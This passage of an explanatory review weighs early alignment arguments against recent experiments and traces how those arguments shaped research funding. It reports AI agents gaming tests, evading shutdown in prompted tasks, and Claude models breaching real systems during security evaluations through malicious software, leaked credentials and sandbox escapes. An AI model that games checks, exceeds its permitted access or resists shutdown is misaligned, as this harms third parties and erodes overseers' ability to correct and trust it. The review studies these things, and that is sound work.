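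How often models cheat also depends on their instructions and on what other agents do. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that strict instructions reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) found that among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem with no record of other agents' work, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. A low cheating rate among agents working alone is therefore a poor predictor of how they will behave in a team.

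Cheating is also hard to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the rates it finds as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. The US standards agency NIST similarly warns that its figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model. Developers can also make any published rate a target, which is presumably one reason to keep test questions private, as Gray Swan does.

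Most importantly, a rate measures how often agents cheat, not how much harm they do. As The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports, AISI warns that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, because more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect. The title of a news report by Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, expresses a common and plausible inference about higher stakes, but the tracker's ordinary tasks don't test it.

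The rates also don't confirm or refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a mind that optimizes the whole future for a fixed set of values. An agent that takes a shortcut on a short task may have no such values, and an agent might have the wrong values without ever taking a shortcut.

### What makes the failure mild or severe

An imperfect proxy does little harm if its errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality. Heavy-tailed errors can make extreme optimization pointless, though a cap on the reward prevents this. Optimization does more harm if errors and quality are linked, so that the options with the most inflated scores are also poor ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes something like this on tasks that are hard to check, where a reviewer's score can be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress, partly because the agents that cheat and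 overstate their results get less done.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found two remedies for omitted attributes. In one, the robot leaves everything outside its objective exactly as it was. Any improvement by that objective is then a real improvement, provided the objective values the attributes it includes correctly. This is hard to arrange because the designer would have to protect many things without being able to list them.

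The other remedy is to keep changing the objective. At each step the person includes the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they require, and replaces the objective before the robot has moved far. This guarantees an improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others and the robot gives up an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources. A robot that would destroy a great deal for a tiny gain could do serious harm before the next update, so the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

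Regular updates and the off switch both require a machine that lets people intervene, and the shutdown theorems show that this is hard to guarantee. Proxy failure is therefore most severe when a powerful optimizer pursues a fixed objective that nobody can correct, and when the objective omits something that competes for the same resources, can fall very far, and is needed for other things to keep their value. Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom meets all of these conditions. Current agents work on limited tasks and their developers can retrain them, so their failures so far are weak evidence for or against his case.

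## What language models and reported incidents show

The forum writers had no capable AI systems to test, but researchers can now ask language models thousands of questions about their preferences and watch AI agents work alone for hours. This lets them test two of the forum writers' predictions: that capable systems come to resemble expected-utility maximizers, and that they seek power as a means to their other goals. Larger models do state more consistent preferences, but the evidence for a general drive towards power is much weaker.

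### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The 500 outcomes included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The team typically asked each question ten times, swapped the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

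They then looked for a single set of utilities that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome varies around an average, so the same question can get different answers. If outcome *x* has average utility μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*), the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Suppose a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a variance of ½. The language model should then choose the horse 84% of the time.

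The fitted utilities also predicted choices the team had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. Larger models had fewer circular preferences. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The utilities that larger models gave to lotteries were closer to the lotteries' expected utilities. When the team asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

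*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting with seven newer models and four subjects: religion, animals, countries and policy. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-back choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject.

The coherence argument predicts this trend but may be wrong about its cause. Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected machines to become consistent because inconsistency wastes resources, but the models here lost nothing by giving circular answers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models have increasingly similar utilities, and suspect that shared training text is the cause. A model that has learned which outcomes people usually prefer could answer consistently without ever having corrected a dominated strategy.

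### What a forced choice can hide

Because answers to survey questions often depend on the wording, *Utility Engineering* rephrased its questions, translated them into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated across all these versions, so superficial wording doesn't explain the result for those two models.

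The order of the options matters more. When choosing between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answers "A" whichever is option A. In either order, it chooses $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A". They support this by showing that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

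But this example can't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. The car is unlikely to be worth exactly $3,000 to GPT-4o, so the model probably answers "A" over a range of sums, as an agent with a gap would. The difference matters because agents with gaps are the counterexample to the coherence argument. A test that demands an answer and averages over the two orders records a gap as a 50–50 choice. The team's finding that preferences become more "complete" with scale therefore means that larger models choose more decisively, which is weaker than satisfying the completeness axiom.

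*Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a harder test of consistency, which arranges statements in "ladders" of seven steps. A model might put the steps in the right order 90% of the time just because the order is obvious, as with donations of increasing size, so the test also compares every step with 30 statements from outside the ladder, with 20 trials per pair. If the model's preferences are coherent, a higher step should beat a given outside statement at least as often as a lower step does.

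A consistent stated preference may also have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* uses its fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour.

### Random and systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues studied whether models that fail at a task fail in the same way each time. They divided the expected error into a systematic part, the squared bias, and a random part, the variance. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it systematic. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 half the time also has a squared error of 9, but its average answer is correct, so all its error is random. *Error-incoherence* is the random share of the expected error, which is 0 for the first model and 1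 for the second.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, partly because harder questions take longer. But even among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

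The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions they were at least as incoherent, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a simple mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced their systematic error (squared bias) faster than their random error (variance). A model can become more incoherent in this sense even when both kinds of error fall. For instance, if the squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 1, the total error falls from 20 to 2 but error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%.

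*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be right, because they measure different things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two described outcomes, which takes one letter and no planning. On easy tasks, *The Hot Mess of AI* also found that larger models were more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues fitted their utilities to averages over repeated answers, which removes much of the random variation. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect in *The Hot Mess of AI* when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, with the variance falling in proportion to the number averaged. An agent acting in the world usually can't average its attempts, because it can't undo the first one. Language models may therefore have a stable ranking of outcomes but pursue it unreliably over long tasks.

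The forum arguments depend on an agent that has stable goals and can pursue them over a long period. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with a clear right answer. They believe the training objectives for their tasks were essentially correct, and worry that systematic error would come to dominate if the objective were wrong. Their experiments therefore don't test Yudkowsky's argument about fragile values, which concerns a wrong objective.

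### Looking for a goal inside a model

An agent that fails at a task may lack the goal or the ability to achieve it. Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried to separate the two by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The model, GPT-OSS-20B, could see a whole grid of walls and open squares as text, and had to cross it one move at a time to reach a goal square.

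The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids, which had 7 squares to a side, and 79% of the time on grids with 15 squares to a side. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a quirk of the layout.

The team then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When the team removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another grid with two equally short paths, the model took the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than it did without the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Habit may therefore have been part of the reason it fetched the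 key when the door was locked, though an observer who saw only that grid would have thought the model was choosing a means to its end.

To study the model's internal map of the grid, the team trained small classifiers to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. The recovered map was blurred. It was right about 70% to 75% of the time and usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid would have been optimal if the recovered map had been accurate. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than a wrong goal, although some mistaken moves would look optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The true grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the recovered map did, 87% against 82.5%.

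It is still unclear whether the model uses this map to decide where to go. Editing the model's activations changed its moves only when the team edited every layer at once. The prompt also told the model what its goal was, so the experiment doesn't show whether it has any goals of its own.

### Instrumental goals in prompted tests

An agent would adopt the goals on Bostrom's list without being told to. In 2025 Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to find out whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue such goals. The tasks fall into six groups: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned, and deception. Another language model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

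In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used these tasks to test OLMo-3-7B-Think at 16 points in its training. The last stage of training was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. One might expect this stage to increase instrumental behaviour, since it directly optimizes the model for success.

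| Point in training | Share of responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After training on example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The final model scored significantly lower than the one at the first of these points. The score of a 32-billion-parameter version, tested only at the first and last points, fell from 35.5% to 22.4%. More reinforcement learning therefore didn't steadily increase the behaviour, though training on sums checked by a program does little to reward acquiring resources.

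The peak is less certain than the decline. At step 200, a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of responses, when chance alone would have produced 46% to 54% agreement given how often the first judge answered yes. For the final model, they agreed on 88%. The decline might also mean only that the model expresses such reasoning less often, not that it reasons this way less often.

The tasks encourage the behaviour. In one, the AI must report on a project that is already behind schedule, and the prompt adds that its boss will be angry, cares only about results and may replace it. Another asks the AI to include steps that people might not notice. Such hints can have a large effect. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B Instruct gave instrumental responses 81.7% of the time when a short addition to the prompt encouraged them, and 2.8%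 when it discouraged them. Omohundro predicted that his drives would appear unless something explicitly counteracted them, and here a short instruction was almost enough to do so. Results that vary so much with the prompt are better evidence of how models follow instructions than of what they would do without any.

Stated preferences give some evidence that depends less on leading questions. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one state makes a good result more likely than another does. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and slacking does so 20% of the time, an agent that values only promotion should value hard work at 0.7 and slacking at 0.2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was much worse when the team substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones in which hard work made promotion less likely. So the models seem to value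 some things as means to other ends.

The same study found only limited signs of a preference for power. Models tended to assign higher utility to outcomes that would give an AI more power without coercion, but this tendency didn't grow with scale, and larger models were more averse to coercive power. Larger models were also less in favour of having their preferences changed, as the Gandhi argument predicts. Mazeika and colleagues point out that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

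### Four incidents during security tests

Incidents outside the laboratory avoid some of these problems because nobody designed them to test a theory. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to find secret information, the "flag", on a fictional organization's machine. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were off limits.

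| Model | What happened | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and used leaked credentials to enter a company's database. | Simulated |
| Internal research model | It lost its target when a test machine shut down on schedule, and broke into an unrelated system. | Simulated, and finally real, at which point it stopped |
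| Claude Opus 4.7 | It mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name, and took and altered user data. | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and broke into another organization's machine. | Part of the exercise |

Anthropic's view of these events changed over the summer. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged by the research model's decision to stop. For the September assessment, Anthropic replayed that moment many times. The model stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

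### Power-seeking or recklessness?

Some of this behaviour resembles the pursuit of goals on Bostrom's list. Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account where it could publish its software. The email provider it tried required a phone number, which cost money, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. This is a clear case of an AI seeking resources without being told to. But the attempt was brief, and the model went back to the task when it found a free email provider. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempts to hide evidence and no coordination between models in any of the incidents.

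Two of the models also tried to quit. When the Opus 4.6 version found it had cut off its own target, it tried to abort the task. A fault in the test software prevented this, and the model tried seven more times. Anthropic also replayed the research model's run with an option to quit without penalty, and the model quit every time within four turns of finding its target gone. One would not expect this from a model with a drive to keep operating, though an agent loses little by abandoning a task it can't complete.

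Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Its analysis of Mythos 5 supports this. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, only about 1% of the model's actions came with written reasoning that clearly identified the systems as real.

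Anthropic then edited the record and let the model continue from there. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this possibility, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software as planned, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it instead.

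A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. This drop suggests that the model's own recent actions outweighed the reminder, and is harder to explain by a fixed goal.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It correctly identified the company as real but assumed that it had permission. In replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. This fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and nearly all of those interactions only read data. It fell to zero when the operator forbade access.

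Training also made a large difference. Anthropic's final training of Mythos 5 omitted some exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In a simulated test with 150 runs for each model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. An automated tester was trying to provoke these actions, and some models correctly judged that they were simulated, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use. But the differences between models suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on how developers train them. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of instrumental convergence, which holds that almost any goal would be enough to produce the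 behaviour.

The configuration error doesn't explain every incident of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unlike the Claude models that used a connection someone had left open, they escaped through a previously unknown security flaw.

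The finding that the Claude models had no further goals isn't conclusive either. It comes from Anthropic, their developer, and relies partly on what the models wrote. Anthropic now says that in July it relied too much on the models' statements about what they believed. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world harm in 27% of its answers when told the answers were private, and in 13% otherwise. Tools for interpreting its internal activity gave weak hints of doubts it hadn't expressed. Anthropic has arranged for an independent investigation by the evaluation organization METR.

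No one can calculate from these reports how often models behave this way. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe, but in most of those transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to do anything similar. The four incidents also came from one partner's tests, in which a model was told to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with very different goals have in common, but these models all had the same goal.

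Anthropic's simulations of tasks outside security come closer to testing that claim. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its test environment in about 60% of runs involving software engineering, data work and server operations, while Mythos 5.1 never did. But none of these tasks could succeed without probing or crossing the boundary, so they tested only whether the models would take a forbidden step when it was necessary. The theory also predicts that agents will seek power when it is merely useful. The shutdown-training experiments tested this more directly, and models trained with an ordinary reward usually gave something up to delay shutdown, though the questions stated what they would gain.

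## How the arguments shaped research agendas

Long before anyone could run experiments like these, people used the forum arguments to decide what to study and fund. The first organization to change course was MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) recounts that Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky came to think that was completely wrong, and this early form of the orthogonality thesis led the institute to turn from speeding up AI to working on alignment around 2003.

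From about 2006 to 2012, the institute mostly built communities interested in existential risk and clear thinking. In 2013, it made mathematical research on idealized agents, which it called Agent Foundations, its main work.

### From forum problems to headings

In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) limited their research agenda to problems that allowed immediate progress, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. They left out program verification, for example, because it already had an active research community.

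Most of their headings cover problems that forum writers had already worked on. The first four in the table are parts of a larger topic, "highly reliable agent designs".

| Heading | Main problem | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can a machine inside the world model that world, and find something like diamond in its model? | De Blanc's 2011 work on goals that outlive the agent's old model of the world |
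| Decision theory | What would follow if a deterministic agent did something it does not do? | Updateless decision theory and the FairBot results |
| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent assign probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove? | Proposals by Demski and Christiano |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a successor that is smarter than itself? | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff on the Löbian obstacle |
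| Error-tolerant agent designs | What would make an agent accept correction? | Omohundro on agents that protect their preferences |
| Value specification | How can an agent learn what to value? | Bostrom on value learning |

"Vingean" refers to the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is to predict a mind smarter than one's own.

Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda has no section on two of the best-known arguments, instrumental convergence and the argument that a capable agent must have a utility function. They assumed instrumental convergence from the start, citing Omohundro for the claim that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, and inferred that most goals would set a superintelligent agent against human interests. They also described good decisions as those that lead to the most expected utility, without asking whether a capable agent must have a utility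 function. The agenda therefore gave researchers a reason to look for flaws in any proposed off switch, but no reason to look for flaws in the premises that made an off switch seem urgent.

### Eight outside reviewers

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI chose five of its best results from the previous 18 months. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei), seven computer science professors and a graduate student took part in the review. Daniel Dewey, a program officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the agenda would make advanced AI safer.

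Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar's paper on a proof system that reasons about itself, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Deep learning has since produced all the leading AI systems, so that case matters most today.

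Open Philanthropy decided against giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years and gave it $500,000 instead. It wanted to keep an unusual line of research going, and it admitted that its assessment was uncertain. The advisers also agreed that MIRI deserved some support for explaining the value alignment problem early and in detail, in writing that went back to 2001. But Open Philanthropy believed that the way MIRI communicated had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

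The review was narrower than its reputation suggests. All five results were in highly reliable agent design, and four of them concerned logical uncertainty. None was about shutdown or human values. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff. It avoided older papers partly because Christiano might have helped write them, as he did with the FairBot paper.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they had too little time to discuss the work. In its reply, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and acknowledged that it might have explained the importance of its results badly.

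### Dewey's one in ten

Dewey published an assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. The best case he could construct for it was that designers who cannot fully describe how an AI should reason don't know what they are doing, so they will make many mistakes, and in a very capable system even a small mistake could be catastrophic. He agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic.

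He doubted that better theories of the same kind would help, and put the chance that they would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms to predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI hoped for much more than inspiration.

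He also noticed that few AI researchers supported this work, although several were taking up MIRI's questions about correcting agents and specifying values. He knew a lack of support could be misleading evidence. MIRI's decision theory had also won few supporters among philosophers, yet he was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy.

Most importantly, he was about 75% confident that training AI to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising than agent design. He gave mature research on agent design a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned AI if they had little other alignment research to draw on. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. That was enough for him to want MIRI to continue at its existing size, since others were unlikely to do the work, but he was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

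Soares replied that some small early decisions are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. He expected similar consequences from building AI without understanding what it means to pursue an objective in the real world.

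Dewey was right about which methods would become important, since developers now train their leading models on human text and human feedback. But he also hoped that a system trained this way would be safe because humans endorsed each step of its reasoning. Nobody has shown that current training achieves this, so Soares's worry is unresolved.

### What logical induction bought

Outside reviewers did not see logical induction in 2016 because MIRI had asked to keep it confidential. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year, close to the annual sum it had earlier refused to give. The main reason for the funding was a very positive review of logical induction by an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone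 comparable who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's research.

Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance, and the review persuaded it only that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable. By then it had also made more grants in the area, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Good Ventures, a foundation that acts on Open Philanthropy's recommendations, lists a further grant of $2,652,500 over two years in its records.

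MIRI was already shifting its main priority away from Agent Foundations. According to its strategy update, its main focus from 2017 to 2020 was a new, engineering-heavy research program. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this new program had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to continue. People sometimes misread this as a verdict on Agent Foundations.

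### MIRI gives up the research

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named public communication and policy change as the new top priority. In June, MIRI (2024) announced that the Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month. The announcement praised the team's "stellar work" but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Demski, a member of the team, was blunter in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024), writing that MIRI had eliminated the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month.

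MIRI's stated reason was that AI was advancing too fast for the theory to be ready in time. Its leaders hoped instead for an international agreement to halt development. They did not say that anyone had refuted the theory, or that machine-learning researchers had found a better one. In the same strategy update, MIRI complained that most of the field was working on the wrong problems or assuming the hard ones away.

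The research has since resumed at Resolution. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists himself, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as the team's members. He accepts much of MIRI's reasoning about time, since he thinks the work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he considers delaying superintelligence a higher priority. He continues the work because the knowledge would be valuable if there were more time.

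Their new employer, Resolution, is a nonprofit that combines theory with experiments. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, and it is 320 times the size of the funder's first grant to MIRI. The money covers the whole organization, so it is not a late endorsement of Agent Foundations. Resolution also makes a new argument for theory, which is that AI systems can now do some of it and that a proof is a better check on their work than a rising test score.

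### Philosophers, causal models and mathematicians

People outside MIRI also took up the forum problems. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, ran a fellowship for philosophers. The center's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* (2023) records a draft by Simon Goldstein on shutdown-seeking AI on 31 May and one by Gallow on instrumental convergence two weeks later. The center also invited papers for a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies*.

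The issue appeared in 2025, and KB's *Digitale Bibliotheek*, a catalogue of the Dutch national library, lists 22 papers in it. At least seven of them, including those by Bales, Gallow, Neth, Sharadin and Thornley, are about expected utility and preferences, instrumental convergence or shutdown. One of the editors shared the first paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, on LessWrong and said it dealt with topics often discussed there. Most of these papers criticize the arguments they examine, so the forums influenced which questions academic philosophers studied more than what they concluded.

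University and company researchers kept some of the questions and replaced the methods. The proofs that capable agents must have learned how their environment works came from work on causal models and do not need Löb's theorem. Work on programs that read each other's code has grown into a wider study of cooperation between AI agents. For instance, Levine describes a problem that Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer posed, which is whether people who delegate a negotiation to AI agents can change the agents' options and incentives so that none of the people ends up worse off, without having to predict how the agents will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a change a safe Pareto improvement and give examples.

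In a survey dated 13 September 2026, Levine invites mathematicians to work on AI safety. He arranges the survey by branch of mathematics, so a logician can start with bounded versions of Löb's theorem and a probabilist with world-models. Each part ends with an open problem that requires no background in the subject. To begin on the FairBot problem, for example, a reader could program two agents with limited proof searches in a weak logical system and record the smallest limit at which they cooperate.

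Much of the survey concerns newer subjects, such as how neural networks represent concepts and which solutions training selects. Levine also has different reasons for worry. He emphasizes a gradual loss of human control, in which competition forces people to delegate to systems they don't understand, until companies, governments and armies consist mostly of AI agents. This doesn't require one machine that maximizes an objective. The mathematics of agents that trust or cooperate with each other therefore remains relevant even without the particular forecast it was once tied to.

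### Years from argument to criticism

The next table compares how long four arguments waited for a formal paper and a serious published criticism.

| Argument | First statement | Formal paper | Main criticism | Years to criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that avoids exploitation maximizes expected utility. | 2007, Omohundro | 2008, Omohundro | 2018, Shah; 2023, Thornley and Bales | 11 to 16 |
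| Agents with most goals seek power. | 2007, Omohundro | 2019, Turner and colleagues | 2023, Gallow | 16 |
| An agent should choose as if setting the output of its decision procedure. | 2009, Yudkowsky | 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares | 2018, Schwarz | 9 |
| A correcting term can make an agent indifferent to shutdown. | 2010, Armstrong | 2015, Soares and colleagues | 2015, Soares and colleagues | 5 |

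The choice of entries involves some judgement. Omohundro's 2008 paper relied on a theorem without proving that it applied to his agents, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares had a theorem about resources a few years before Turner's. Readers also raised some objections long before they attracted much attention. Tim Tyler made the central point about utility functions in his exchange with Wei Dai, but Shah did not develop it into a well-known criticism until 2018.

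The argument that researchers were trying to build on was criticized soonest. Soares and colleagues needed a working shutdown mechanism, so they tested Armstrong's and reported how it failed. The two arguments that went longest without criticism were those people used to explain why the research mattered. Schwarz, who had refereed the formal paper on functional decision theory, criticized the theory the year after the paper came out.

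A shortage of critics probably explains more of the delay than the difficulty of the arguments does. Gallow's draft appeared the same year a safety organization paid philosophers to study the subject. Thorstad thinks that theorists wrote the power-seeking theorems because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people. If so, the sceptics influenced research before they published much, though readers can't confirm the theorists' motives from the theorems alone.

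### Did the method help?

The forum writers arguably found real problems before anyone could observe them. The funding reviews are good evidence for this because the reviewers thought poorly of the mathematics and complained about the lack of progress on these problems. Even so, Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with sharpening the value alignment problem, and Dewey thought MIRI's questions about correction and human values were attracting serious researchers. Researchers still study those questions. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), for example, includes work by Google DeepMind researchers on why language models sometimes resist shutdown.

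Critics can answer that the same method led researchers to focus on idealized maximizers and leave mistakes uncorrected for a decade or more. The delays in the table support this criticism, and the problem has not entirely gone away. Levine, for example, uses the money pump for circular preferences to explain why agents might maximize expected utility but does not mention incomplete preferences, although he claims only that competition may favour such agents. The stakes are also higher than they were in 2008. Thorstad points to the summit on existential risk that the British prime minister Rishi Sunak convened in 2023, and argues that concern on this scale needs a correspondingly strong argument.

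Part of this criticism is unfair to MIRI. Its researchers studied agents that act on proofs because they could prove results about such agents, and they knew real systems would look different. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their results might seem like artifacts of formal logic, but gave reasons to think some of the obstacles would reappear in probabilistic systems. The mistake was more in how confidently people drew forecasts from these models than in the choice of models.

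Studies of the field's culture help explain how that confidence lasted. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, examines web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. It argues that these activities reinforce each other, so the community recruits people and produces knowledge through the same channels. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analyses a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds only fragile links between AI safety and AI ethics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, the field escaped some of academia's burdens but perhaps also lost some of academia's strengths. An insular community has fewer people who would gain from showing that it is wrong, though it can still be right.

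Others argue that today's mainstream safety work draws little from the forums. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and learning from human feedback both came out of machine learning, and neither uses the theorems about ideal agents. The 2025 review lists Anthropic's safety teams, none of which has a name from the 2014 agenda. They cover interpretability, evaluations, control and safeguards, among other subjects.

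The techniques do seem to have developed separately, but the people involved were connected. Christiano co-wrote the FairBot paper, and his writing on learning from humans persuaded Dewey to prefer that approach. Olah, who advised on the 2016 review, appears in the 2025 list as the head of Anthropic's interpretability team. These connections make some influence likely, but they can't show whether the forum arguments led anyone into the field or whether the forums simply appealed to people who already had the same worries.

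Agendas and citations are imperfect evidence of influence because authors cite works that didn't influence them and absorb ideas from blogs they never cite. Grant reports are more candid than most documents, but MIRI's staff read the 2016 report before publication. No document records what researchers would have worked on if SL4 and LessWrong had never existed.

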